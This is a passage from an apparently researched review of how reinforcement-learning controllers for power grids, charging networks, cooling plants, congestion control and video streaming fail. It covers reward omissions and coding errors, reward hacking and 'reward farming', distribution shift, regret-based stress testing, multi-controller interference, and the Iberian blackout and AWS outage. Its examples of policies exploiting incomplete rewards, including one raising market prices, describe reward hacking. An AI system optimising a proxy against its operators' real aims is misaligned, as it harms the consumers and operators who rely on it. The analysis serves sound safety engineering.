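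Anguiano Batanero and colleagues also checked for what they call "reward farming" by scoring the policies with a second formula, which adds the cost of energy losses to the cost of blackouts. The policies did well on it too. But the second formula shares some of the first one's omissions, including the lack of a penalty for switching, and the researchers had lifted the simulator's limits on how many lines and substations could change at once. Frequent switching wears out circuit breakers on a real grid, but that wear wouldn't affect either score.

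Sometimes the omission is a programming error. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own simulation, in which controllers assign electric cars to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. The reward was meant to penalise long detours. For two of the controllers, the program scaled the distance to between 0 and 1 and then divided it by 10,000 again at the end of each trip. The penalty could therefore never exceed a ten-thousandth of its intended maximum. Another controller in the same comparison received the distance in metres and kept the full penalty, so the controllers had different objectives.

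A second error made the program apply the rejection penalty every second, instead of once, when a car could not get a place at a station. In one configuration, the program recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per run, although only 75 cars had set out. The simulations still finished and gave plausible results. Moumni and colleagues did not isolate the effect of either error on waiting times or energy delivered, so it is not known whether these confirmed errors in the objective caused harm.

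In networks, the nearest example comes from *CCLab*, a testing tool that trains an adversary to disturb a congestion controller's measurements. Its designers first rewarded the adversary with the negative of the controller's reward. After preliminary experiments, they replaced this formula, partly so that the adversary could not reduce link use simply by reducing congestion.

A simulated electricity market raises the question of whose wishes define the true objective. Kell (2020), in *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies*, trained a policy to bid on behalf of generating companies. When the companies it controlled had enough capacity, its bids affected the average price of electricity. A price cap at about twice the average market price greatly reduced the effect. Consumers and the regulator would object to such a policy, though the companies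 would not. Similarly, if a sender takes most of a shared link for its own user, the link's other users would object.

The lack of cases from live facilities is weak evidence that exploitation is rare there. Few learned controllers are in routine service, and suppliers such as Siemens don't publish their reward functions. DeepThermal's published boiler tests lasted an hour or two, which is too short for wear to show. The damage would also appear in quantities that the reward leaves out, and often nobody records those at every step.

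### Better weights, hard limits and separate objectives

Control engineers can reply that these problems are not unique to learning. Model predictive control also has a cost function with weights, and an operator who picks an oxygen set-point by hand also trades efficiency against emissions. On this view, a misspecified reward is an ordinary design error that engineers can correct with better weights, hard limits or separate objectives.

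*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a deliberately simple exercise with no temperature limits, in which the best policy is to run no chillers. The reward for BCOOLER, a controller that ran the cooling at two real sites, also left out temperature limits. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step.

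The limits made this reward workable. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) gave BCOOLER 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. At each step, the program generates up to 100,000 actions that satisfy all 59. A learned model predicts each action's energy use and, separately, its effect on each of the 24 conditions. The program discards any action predicted to break a limit, with a margin for the model's uncertainty, and chooses among the rest mainly by predicted energy use. A predicted violation therefore rules out an action, however much energy it would save and however well it meets the other limits. In three-month trials against the existing controller, BCOOLER used 9 and 13 per cent less energy. It kept within the 24 limits about as reliably as the existing controller, though neither always did.

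Better reward design can also work in a network. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* uses a reward based on a sender's relative delay, which is its round-trip time divided by that of an empty path. The reward is highest when the relative delay multiplied by the square root of the sending rate equals a fixed target. If the target is 1 and the queue has doubled the round-trip time, the best rate is a quarter of the link's capacity, because 2 × √0.25 = 1. Senders with the same relative delay have the same best rate, so maximising the reward leads to equal shares even though no sender can observe the others. The proof assumes that every sender pursues this reward, and training still has to find the policy that maximises it.

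Better weights are a more limited remedy. *Reinforcement Learning-based Admission Control in Delay-sensitive Service Systems* (2020) calculates its reward's parameters from the operator's stated goal, which is safer than guessing them. But no weights can express some preferences. Suppose a boiler has three settings. The first scores 1 on efficiency and 0 on emissions, the second scores 0.45 on both, and the third scores 0 on efficiency and 1 on emissions. If the weights add up to 1, the second setting's weighted score is always 0.45, and one of the others always scores at least 0.5. The policy will therefore never choose the second setting, even if the operator prefers it to the other two. Requiring a score of at least 0.4 on each objective would leave only that setting.

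All these remedies depend on somebody knowing what is missing. The building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could easily tell whether a situation was unacceptable but found it very hard to list all such situations. Their first list was sometimes so strict that it left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The engineers corrected it during the trials, partly by looking for sensible actions that the existing controller took but BCOOLER was not allowed to take. They also found sensors whose units did not match those of the limits, an error like the one in the charging simulation. An omitted limit is harder to discover than an excessive one, because the controller keeps running and its reward looks good.

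Leaving terms out is also rarely harmless in theory. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true return. They prove that, across all policies, including randomized ones, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward cannot guide a controller. An omission may still be safe if operators or designers choose hard limits that confine the controller to a small set of policies.

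The omitted quantity must also be measured often enough to include directly in the reward. A station that learns about tube wear only at its annual inspection can't do this when the program calculates the reward every 30 seconds. It can use a model that estimates wear from temperature and pressure, but that estimate is another proxy, and the station can check it against the tubes only once a year.

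## Conditions the controller was not trained for

Even with a complete reward, a controller can fail under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by what has changed: the starting state of a run, the system's response to an action, how measurements relate to the true state, the reward, or how the policy runs. Suppose a boiler's oxygen analyser drifts and reads half a percentage point too high. The furnace behaves as before, but the policy now reduces the air when there is no excess to remove.

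### Three sources of shift

A simulator may differ from the real system. A policy trained in a static wind-farm simulator, for example, has not been trained on the delay between turning a turbine and the effect of the turn. For networks, researchers often record how fast data moved on real paths and replay those speeds in an emulator. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning in situ* that a sender's speed depends partly on how much data it sends at a time and on its congestion control. If a policy requests larger pieces of data than the original sender did, the recording no longer shows the speed the policy would have achieved on the real path.

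Equipment and traffic also change over time. Boilers wear, so DeepThermal needs regular retraining. For networks, *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) distinguishes covariate shift from concept drift. In covariate shift the traffic itself changes, as when viewers start streaming over satellite links. The old records are still correct, but the controller needs additional ones for the new traffic. In concept drift the network responds differently to the same traffic, as when a new congestion-control algorithm is introduced. Some of the old records then show the wrong response, but it is hard to tell which, and discarding too many loses rare cases that took years to collect.

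The training data may contain few or no examples of rare events. A boiler upset that lasts ten minutes and happens once a year supplies about one record in 50,000, which has little effect on an average over all the records. Slow network connections are a milder example. Yan and colleagues found that paths slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for 14 per cent of viewing time on their video site but 83 per cent of stalls (pauses while the player waits for data). Training that weights all viewing time equally therefore puts little weight on the conditions where most stalls occur.

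Ordinary tests can miss how a controller will behave in conditions it was not trained for. In *ReForge* (2026), three learned controllers for video bitrate scored within about 3 per cent of each other on two sets of traces (recordings of network speed) like those in their training. They remained alike on one set of unfamiliar traces but behaved very differently in other unfamiliar conditions. An operator who compared them only on familiar traces would have no reason to prefer one.

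### Why a low reward is not enough

Engineers who look for such failures can't simply search for low rewards. If a link loses nearly all its capacity, every sender delivers little data, and if wet coal arrives, every boiler controller loses efficiency. Regret takes this into account by comparing the controller with the best alternative under the same conditions. For a scenario e, meaning a particular sequence of outside conditions such as link capacity and packet loss,

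R(e) = J(best alternative; e) − J(controller; e)

where J is the expected total reward over the scenario. Suppose a controller scores 0.10 during a near-outage in which the best alternative scores 0.12. Its regret is 0.02, so a different controller would hardly have helped. If it scores 0.35 in another scenario where the alternative scores 0.85, its regret is 0.50. The second result has the higher reward but is much stronger evidence of a fault.

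Calculating regret requires both controllers to face identical conditions. A network emulator can arrange this, but a power plant can't repeat its operating conditions exactly. Engineers would have to calculate the plant's regret in a simulator, whose errors would affect the result, or alternate the controllers many times and compare averages. The averages would show which controller is better overall but could hide a large loss during a few hours of unusual operation.

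### REGUARD's search for high regret

Hè and colleagues built REGUARD, a tool that searches for scenarios with high regret. They applied it to Sage and to two other existing RL policies: Pensieve, which chooses the bitrate of each few-second chunk of video, and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to servers.

The search is an RL problem in which a second policy sets the network conditions step by step, and its reward is the regret of the controller under test. An outage produces little reward because the alternatives fail too. The operator can restrict the search to realistic conditions, for example by capping packet loss or limiting how quickly capacity can change.

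Sage is compared with BBR, Cubic and NewReno, an older TCP rule. Each of the four controllers runs in its own copy of an emulated link, so their packets never mix, and capacity, delay and loss change at the same moment in every copy. The conventional controller that scores best over the scenario becomes the reference. Park's references are three simple rules. One sends each job to the server that would finish it soonest, another to the server with the shortest queue, and the third to the fastest server. Pensieve's reference is an exhaustive search through the possible bitrates for the next few chunks, using the actual future bandwidth. No real controller knows the future bandwidth, so some of Pensieve's regret is unavoidable.

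Any scenario the search finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad. Hè and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the search can fall short:

R(found scenario) ≥ R(worst scenario) − ε − δ

Here ε is the search's shortfall, and δ is how far the chosen reference falls short of the best one in the true worst case. The paper doesn't prove that the search keeps ε small, so an operator can't treat the largest regret found as an upper bound. The method also can't detect a weakness that the controller shares with all its references.

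### The losses it found

The paper's abstract gives a performance loss of 43 to 64 per cent for each of the three controllers. The detailed results support these percentages for Sage and Park but report Pensieve's gap only on a logarithmic scale. The last two columns of the table show the gap after the researchers added protective rules and repeated the search.

| Controller | Gap on normal traces | Gap in scenarios found | After one round of rules | After three rounds |
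|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% (33.5% in the repeated search) | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve (logarithm to base 10) | 1.09 | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.24 |

Sage performs poorly when a fast link also loses packets intermittently. In one such scenario, which the researchers consider feasible, its throughput was 94 per cent lower than BBR's. The percentages in the table understate such losses of throughput because the testers also give points for short delays. A controller that fills the link without a queue or losses scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. One with 6 per cent of that throughput and no queue scores 0.60 × 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.286, which is only 66 per cent lower. Even a sender that delivered almost nothing would score only about 71 per cent lower, so Sage's largest gap, 70.2 per cent, probably reflects an almost complete loss of throughput.

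A 50-second run shows how the collapse develops. When capacity fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to regain half the old size. BBR did so in 50 milliseconds. Faster recovery isn't necessarily better while the link is still slow, because BBR's window averaged 1,097 packets over the next second, and a 5-megabit-per-second link needs about 2.6 seconds to deliver that many 1,500-byte packets. Sage's clearer fault is that its window grew slowly after capacity returned. Following the longest slow period, it took 1.85 seconds to exceed 100 packets, while BBR's window exceeded 1,000 within a second.

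Pensieve's result is harder to interpret. Its score for each chunk is

r = b/1000 − 4.3 × stall − |b − b′|/1000

where b is the bitrate in kilobits per second, b′ is the previous bitrate and the stall is in seconds. A logarithmic gap of 4.84 corresponds to about 69,000 points, compared with 12 on normal traces. The highest bitrate earns only 4.3 points per chunk, so nearly all of that gap must come from stalls, and it would take about four and a half hours of extra stalling to produce it. At one point in the scenarios, bandwidth was 0.001 megabits per second. At that speed, a four-second chunk takes about 20 minutes to arrive even at the lowest bitrate. Pensieve chose the highest bitrate, which is certainly a mistake, but no viewer would still be waiting. Because the penalty for stalling has no upper limit, the search could earn a high reward from near-outages, which regret was supposed to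 rule out.

Park's fault is the easiest to recognise. In the scenarios found, Park sent 76 per cent of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6 per cent normally, even though at least one fast server was idle when it made 98 per cent of its decisions.

None of these figures measures how often such conditions occur. If they occurred 1 per cent of the time and traffic was otherwise normal, Sage's average gap would be only about 2.3 per cent. An operator might accept that for file transfers but not for a service that has to work during every disturbance.

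### Runtime rules and retraining

REGUARD also uses the comparisons to protect the controller. Where the regret is large and the reference does better from a given state, REGUARD records whether the controller was too aggressive or too cautious. It then learns short rules that recognise such states from the controller's current measurements, with thresholds based on normal traffic. One rule for Sage adds a fixed step to its action to make it send faster when packet loss has just risen into the highest 5 per cent of its normal range, the RTT is in the lowest quarter and the recent delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. If no rule applies, REGUARD leaves Sage's action unchanged.

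The rules give Pensieve a range of permitted bitrates and Park a set of permitted servers. The protected controller then chooses the permitted option that the original policy rated highest. The reference controllers don't run during operation, so the rules need little computing time. Sage must decide every 10 milliseconds, and the rules raised the share of that time it uses from 41 to about 50 per cent.

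The first set of rules removed 85 per cent of the gap for Pensieve, 80 per cent for Sage and 79 per cent for Park on scenarios of the same kind that the researchers had not used to learn the rules. On normal traces, the rules reduced the small remaining gap by 19 to 36 per cent. Their results varied more on difficult scenarios from other search tools. For Sage, they removed at least 90 per cent of the gap in two sets of these scenarios, but for Pensieve and Park they removed only 22 and 36 per cent in another.

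Hè and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative, retraining the policy on the difficult scenarios, but every version they tried gave less protection than the rules. Retraining also damaged normal performance, increasing the gap by up to 24 per cent for Pensieve, 81 per cent for Park and a factor of about 15 for Sage, which would take Sage from 1.7 to roughly 25 per cent. They attribute this to the neural network using the same weights in every state. An adjustment that makes Sage send faster after a loss also changes what it does on a healthy link, whereas a rule has no effect outside its own conditions.

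That explanation is plausible, but Sage's retraining was at a disadvantage in the comparison. The researchers continued Sage's offline training on its own runs in the difficult scenarios. Those runs consist largely of the slow recoveries they wanted to eliminate. The rules, by contrast, came from comparisons with BBR and the other references. A fairer test would add the references' runs to the retraining data.

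The rule for Sage, to send faster when loss is high and RTT is low, can also make congestion worse. Sending faster is right if the loss is random. But the same readings can occur when several senders overfill a router with a very small buffer, which drops packets before a noticeable queue forms, and sending faster would then add to the congestion. The testers' score ignores fairness between flows, so nothing in it discourages Sage from taking capacity from other senders.

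All of these results come from emulation or simulation. Sage at least ran on a real Linux network stack in the emulator, while Pensieve and Park ran in simulators like those used to train them.

### Pensieve with real viewers

Pensieve's developers reported in 2017 that it improved on earlier methods by 12 to 25 per cent, based mainly on emulation. Yan and colleagues then tested it outside the simulator, in a trial on Puffer, a free website that streams live television. For about eight months in 2019, the site randomly assigned each viewing session to one of five controllers without telling the viewer which. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams lasting 13.1 years in total.

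Pensieve was the only RL policy. The simplest controller, BBA, chose a bitrate from the amount of video waiting in the player's buffer. Two others used model predictive control (MPC) with a simple forecast of network speed. The researchers' controller, Fugu, combined MPC with a neural network that predicted how long each chunk would take to arrive, so it had a learned model but no learned policy. The researchers measured picture quality with SSIM, which compares the compressed picture with the original.

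| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality (SSIM, dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| MPC, cautious version | 0.12% | 16.01 |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA but delivered a worse picture. The difference in stalls could easily be due to chance. Only 4 per cent of streams stalled, so even with about two and a half years of video per controller, the 95 per cent confidence interval for time stalled extended 13 to 21 per cent either side of the average. Many earlier studies claimed gains of about that size from hours or days of testing.

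Distribution shift is one possible reason for Pensieve's poor result, since network speeds on Puffer differed markedly from those in its training traces. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained another version on traces from Puffer and ran it for a month in early 2020. It did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. The simulator used for training still replayed speeds without modelling how they depend on chunk size or other traffic. Pensieve also maximised bitrate, on which it came second of the five, whereas the trial measured picture quality. It received no information about the quality of each chunk.

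Fugu gives cleaner evidence about simulators. The researchers trained one version on data from real viewers and another in an emulator, then ran both on the site. The emulator-trained version performed far worse than every other controller in the trial, although it had the same design as the version trained on real data. This shows how much the training environment can matter, though the result is for a learned predictor rather than an RL policy.

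### Later trials

*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a more favourable but modest result for RL from a week-long trial at Facebook. The policy chose higher bitrates than the existing rules every day, with a similar or lower rate of stalls, and people watched 0.2 per cent longer. A gain that small is worth having at Facebook's scale, but most operators would need a very long time to detect it.

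Puffer kept running, so researchers could study change over time. Fugu's developers had retrained it every day. Dietmüller and colleagues report that, over almost 900 days, this improved picture quality by only 0.17 per cent over a version that was never retrained, and cut the time stalled by about 4 per cent on average. In some months the retrained version stalled twice as much as the old one. The researchers attribute these results to the choice of data, since random samples consist mostly of ordinary sessions. Their own system, Memento, keeps unusual samples and retrains the predictor only when new data cover something the old data did not. In a nine-month trial on Puffer, it retrained the predictor seven times and stalled 14 per cent less than the version that was never retrained, with a 0.13 per cent loss of picture quality. A fixed retraining schedule, like the one planned for DeepThermal,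 may therefore be less useful than a good selection of records.

Gelato had the strongest result of any RL controller on the site. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Plume* how they trained it on traces from Puffer, giving extra weight to uncommon kinds of connection. Over a year from October 2022, Gelato stalled 81 per cent less than BBA and 78 per cent less than a February 2019 version of Fugu, with better picture quality than either. The comparison used Puffer's random assignment, but Gelato's developers did the analysis. A version trained on randomly chosen traces stalled 45 per cent less than CausalSim, another controller on the site, and giving extra weight to uncommon traces raised the reduction to 75 per cent.

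Gelato shows that the 2020 result does not apply to all RL controllers. Its training included the picture quality of each chunk, which Pensieve never received, and gave more weight to slow connections. But its training traces came from the same website where it was later tested, so the trial is weak evidence of how it would perform on another service. *SABR* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still describes poor performance in unfamiliar network conditions as a common weakness of learned bitrate controllers, because most of them train on a limited set of traces.

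## Several controllers acting on the same system

A controller's operating conditions include the other controllers on the same system, but its training often leaves them out. An interaction failure occurs when each controller meets its own objective but the joint result is still bad. In the greedy wind farm, for example, each turbine maximises its own output, but the farm as a whole produces less than it could. Testing the turbines one at a time would not reveal this failure.

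Those turbines compete for a shared resource, as senders compete for the capacity of a link. Controllers can also make a system oscillate by repeatedly undoing each other's corrections or by correcting the same error twice. If many sites run copies of one policy, a single weakness can make them all fail at once.

### Loops that disturb each other

In mobile networks built to the Open RAN specifications, applications from different suppliers can control the same base stations. Two applications conflict directly when they set the same parameter, and indirectly when they set different parameters that affect the same quantity. For example, antenna tilt and the signal level at which phones change cells both move a cell's boundary. Conflicts between goals, such as saving energy and spreading load, are harder to notice.

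Suppose cell A serves 80 users and its neighbour, B, serves 10. An energy-saving application switches B off whenever it has fewer than 20 users, so B's users move to A, which now has 90. A load-balancing application responds to any cell with more than 85 users by switching on a neighbour and moving 10 users there, which returns the network to its starting state, and the cycle repeats. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they keep moving users between cells, and the restarts may use up the energy saved. Allowing B to switch off only if A would stay at or below 85 users would end the cycle. Writing that condition requires knowing both rules, however, and learned policies have no written thresholds, so engineers would have to run the two policies together to discover the cycle.

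On a power grid, several plants may regulate the voltage at the same substation. They do it with reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Suppose n plants measure the same gap, e, between the voltage and its target, and each makes a change that would remove a share k of the gap if it acted alone. After one step, the gap is

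e′ = (1 − n·k)·e

With k equal to 1, a single plant removes the whole gap at once, which looks ideal in a test. Two such plants turn a gap of +4 kilovolts into −4, then back into +4. Three turn it into −8 and then +16. With n plants, the gap shrinks only if n·k is below 2, so at a k of 0.5, three plants settle and four oscillate indefinitely. A reward for fast correction favours a k near 1, and training with one plant does not penalise the overcorrection that several would cause together. Real plants respond with different delays, which changes the exact limits, but adding plants can still make a stable arrangement unstable. Like the mobile example, this is a calculation, not a measurement from a live system.

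One remedy is to train the controllers together. In the wind farm benchmark of Bizon Monroc and colleagues, each turbine can have its own policy, but all work towards a common reward, such as the farm's total power. One of the benchmark's training methods treats the turbines separately, while another estimates returns from observations of the whole farm. Joint training is practical for a farm with one owner, but plants owned by competing companies have no common reward unless a grid operator or regulator imposes one.

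### Copies of one policy

Suppose 100 plants each use a controller that fails in 1 per cent of situations. If the failures are independent, an average of one plant fails at a time, and the chance that ten or more fail together is less than one in a million. If all 100 run the same policy on the same measurements, they all fail together 1 per cent of the time. The average is one failing plant in both cases, so a test that measures only the average won't reveal the difference. Real plants that share a policy fall between these cases, because their local measurements differ but a storm or a rise in voltage can affect many of them at once.

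Copies can also cause the overload themselves. According to Hè and colleagues, Park, the policy that assigns jobs to servers, doesn't observe how busy each server is and estimates its load only from the work Park itself has sent. If ten copies shared the same servers, each could treat a server as idle while the other nine were filling it. The published tests used one copy at a time, so this problem could not have appeared.

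### The Sussex study of competing senders

The most detailed evidence on interactions between learned controllers comes from congestion control. In their October 2025 study, Mazilu and colleagues at the University of Sussex analysed 6,270 flows, or streams of packets from one sender to one receiver, over 404 hours. They compared Orca, Sage and Astraea with Cubic and BBRv3. They also included Vivace, which has no pre-trained policy and adjusts its rate through small trials as it runs. They left out Aurora to keep their charts readable. In an earlier study, they had found that Aurora performed poorly, particularly when flows competed.

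The researchers ran all the tests on emulated links and ran each sharing experiment five times. In the basic experiment, two flows with the same controller shared a 100-megabit link, and the second flow started a quarter of the way through the first one's run. To give the flows time to settle, the researchers compared them only over the last 500 round trips. They reported a goodput ratio, which is the useful data rate of the slower flow divided by that of the faster one, so 1 means equal shares.

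When the router's buffer held one bandwidth-delay product, Orca's ratio was consistently below 0.5, meaning that one flow received more than twice as much bandwidth as the other. With a buffer of 0.2 bandwidth-delay products, Orca was much fairer, but still less fair than Cubic. With a buffer of four, it was fairer than Cubic at some round-trip times. Since Orca runs on top of Cubic, these results are strong evidence that the learned policy can disrupt the sharing that Cubic achieves by itself.

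Astraea, whose training rewarded equal shares, was much fairer as long as conditions resembled those in its training. That training covered round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds and links of 40 to 100 megabits per second. When both flows had round-trip times of 160 to 200 milliseconds, the shares became less equal. In another test, four flows with a 200-millisecond round trip quickly settled at very unequal rates and stayed there, with the first flow taking capacity from those that joined later. Astraea could still be fair outside its training range, though. It shared capacity fairly when one flow had a 20-millisecond round trip and the other had one of up to 200. Cubic and Vivace both shared poorly in the same situation.

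Two Sage flows generally shared bandwidth well, but they could take a long time to reach equal rates. In one test with an 80-millisecond round trip, this took 110 seconds, by which time many ordinary downloads would have finished.

The researchers also arranged three 100-megabit links in a row, with one long flow across all three and a short flow on each. Under proportional fairness, a common standard, the long flow should get 25 megabits per second and each short flow 75, because the long flow uses capacity on every link. Astraea stayed close to this division within its training range, although none of the learned controllers had trained on such a layout. Sage's long flow took more than an equal share at round-trip times of 20 to 60 milliseconds with the two larger buffers.

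BBRv3, which is not a learned controller, also shared bandwidth unfairly with a copy of itself when the buffer was large. Mazilu and colleagues traced this to flows that started just after the existing flow had briefly reduced its traffic to measure the empty path. The new flow then ended its start-up phase too early and underestimated the link's capacity. The researchers could identify the cause because BBR has documented phases, but they caution that they can offer only plausible explanations for the learned controllers' behavior.

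### Sharing a link with Cubic

A learned controller will usually share links with senders that still use Cubic. The table shows what happened when one flow of each controller competed with one Cubic flow. BDP stands for bandwidth-delay product.

| Controller | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Takes most of the link | Depends on which flow starts first | Usually gets less than Cubic |
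| Sage | Tends to take more than Cubic, with large variation | Gives up most of the link | Gives up most of the link |
| Astraea | Fairly even at most round-trip times | Gets less as the round-trip time rises | Gets almost nothing above 60 ms |
| BBRv3 | Takes most of the link | Takes most of the link | More even at long round-trip times |

Astraea gives up bandwidth to Cubic in large buffers because Cubic fills them, and Astraea's training penalised the resulting delay. Orca's share depends on which flow starts first, because Orca relies on estimates of the lowest round-trip time and the highest bandwidth, and it can't measure either if Cubic has already filled the link. With a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product and a 100-millisecond round trip, the flows converged to equal shares when Cubic started first. When Orca started first, it took over the link, so testing only one starting order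 would have been misleading.

When buffers were small, adding more Cubic flows did not restore the balance. Orca still received close to 100 times the average Cubic flow's rate, and Astraea received at least ten times that average. Sage's rate ranged from equal to the average Cubic flow's to 100 times as high.

These results affect which companies have a reason to switch. The first company to replace Cubic with Sage could slow its own traffic on paths with larger buffers, even if everyone would benefit once all companies switched. A company that chose Orca could speed up its traffic on paths with small buffers by slowing other users' traffic, and it would see only the improvement in its own measurements.

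### Changing paths and random loss

Mazilu and colleagues also tested how a single flow responds to changing network conditions. Every ten seconds for five minutes, they drew a new capacity between 1 and 100 megabits per second and a new base round-trip time between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Over 50 runs, Cubic used the available capacity best, with BBRv3 slightly behind. Astraea achieved less than half the optimum, and Sage did worst. Part of the reason is that Astraea and Orca compare the current round-trip time with the lowest they have observed, so they can't distinguish a longer path from a queue. All three learned controllers were trained on changes in capacity but not on changes in base round-trip time.

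Although the tests ran only one flow at a time, the weakness could cause an interaction failure between layers. Suppose a central traffic-engineering controller moves flows to a less busy path, and their round-trip time rises from 40 to 90 milliseconds with no queue. Astraea senders would tend to slow down as if the new path were congested. The central controller would then measure less demand and might give them less capacity at the next update. The Sussex tests did not include a routing controller, so this possibility has yet to be tested.

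The study describes the learned controllers as resistant to non-congestive (random) loss, while Hè and colleagues found that Sage's throughput can collapse when a fast link loses packets intermittently. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests measured different things.

In the Sussex test, the round-trip time stayed at 100 milliseconds while the capacity and a random loss rate between 0 and 5 per cent changed every ten seconds. The three learned controllers did slightly better than they had with a changing round-trip time. However, this test both added random loss and removed the delay changes that had reduced their performance. The result shows that random loss did less harm than those changes, but it does not show that the controllers filled the link. Vivace outperformed all three. Cubic and BBRv3 had severe difficulties. BBRv3 is designed to hold back once losses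 exceed 2 per cent, and losses in this test averaged about 2.5 per cent.

REGUARD's scenario, by contrast, came from a search for large gaps, and BBR stayed close to full capacity in it. REGUARD's emulator can also concentrate losses in short bursts, whereas the Sussex test kept one random loss rate for ten seconds and reported averages over each five-minute flow. So Sage may tolerate steady random loss but still collapse under a particular intermittent pattern. Neither test had other senders on the link, so neither shows how Sage responds to loss caused by competing traffic.

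### The Iberian blackout

A failure of conventional automation shows how much damage interactions between controllers can do outside an emulator. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal 5,900, which was all the demand in both countries. Restoring it took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

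ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published a 49-member expert panel's final report in March 2026. The panel concluded that the blackout had many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators (ENTSO-E, 2026).

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's media briefing, lists the disconnections in order. Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57, followed by 727 megawatts in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts across several provinces one second later. Together, these equalled about 6 per cent of the load eventually lost. By 12:33:21, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

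Protection systems disconnected generators because the voltage was too high. Some of those generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. Protection systems that worked as intended therefore made the grid's problem worse while protecting their own generators. The panel also found many protection settings that diverged from the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid, so the blackout was not purely an interaction failure.

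Ordinary controls had the same kind of side effect. Many Spanish renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, which keeps their reactive power in constant proportion to their output whatever the voltage. If such a plant produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power, cutting its output to 50 megawatts means it absorbs only 10 megavars, and the voltage rises even if it was already too high. Some plants could change their output almost instantly.

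Human operators were also part of the interaction. Before the blackout, they had damped oscillations on the grid by following a protocol shared by the French and Spanish operators. This worked but raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. Low voltage during the oscillations had also forced staff to disconnect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff, who switched them by hand, had no time to connect the rest. According to pv magazine, operators also lacked real-time monitoring of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

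Automatic load shedding, the last line of defence, disconnects consumers. It activated in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Shedding load helps when generation is short, but it also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

None of the causes listed by ENTSO-E involves a learned controller. Controllers that respond to voltage, learned or conventional, might have helped where the fixed power factor did not. ENTSO-E considers its recommended remedies already technically feasible, so better voltage control doesn't require RL. Whichever type the plants adopt, engineers would need to test many controllers together, because a fast response that works at one plant can overshoot when neighbouring plants respond too.

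### The AWS outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, had a failure on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the problem started in DNS, the directory that translates internet names into addresses.

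One program, the Planner, regularly produced plans for distributing traffic to DynamoDB, a database service. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into the directory. AWS ran three copies so that the failure of one would not stop the updates. The fault then developed as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and started to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
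2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied the latest of them.
3. The slow Enactor overwrote this plan with its old one, because it had made its check only once, at the start.
4. The other Enactor, which was now deleting outdated plans, deleted the old plan while it was in use.

This removed every address for the database's main entry point in the region. It also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the directory after more than two and a half hours. Each Enactor had completed the steps in its program. The fault, which AWS calls a latent defect, could occur only when at least two Enactors were running at once.

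The recovery caused another failure. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to keep a lease, a regularly renewed registration, for each one. Many leases had expired during the database failure, and the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before finishing. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes this state as "congestive collapse", the term network engineers use when retransmissions overwhelm a link. AWS had no recovery procedure for it. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that manage the leases, and the system recovered about three hours after the directory did.

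Later that morning, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, took working capacity out of service. They use automatic health checks to remove faulty machines. New machines failed these checks because their network settings had not arrived yet, then returned to service when the next check succeeded. This repeated removal and return overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic transfer of traffic that removed healthy machines too. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and the connection errors ended after engineers disabled the automatic transfer at 9:36.

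AWS attributes these failures to conventional automation and mentions no learned controller. Afterwards, it switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and new tests for the recovery process that had collapsed.

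## Checking a controller before it is used

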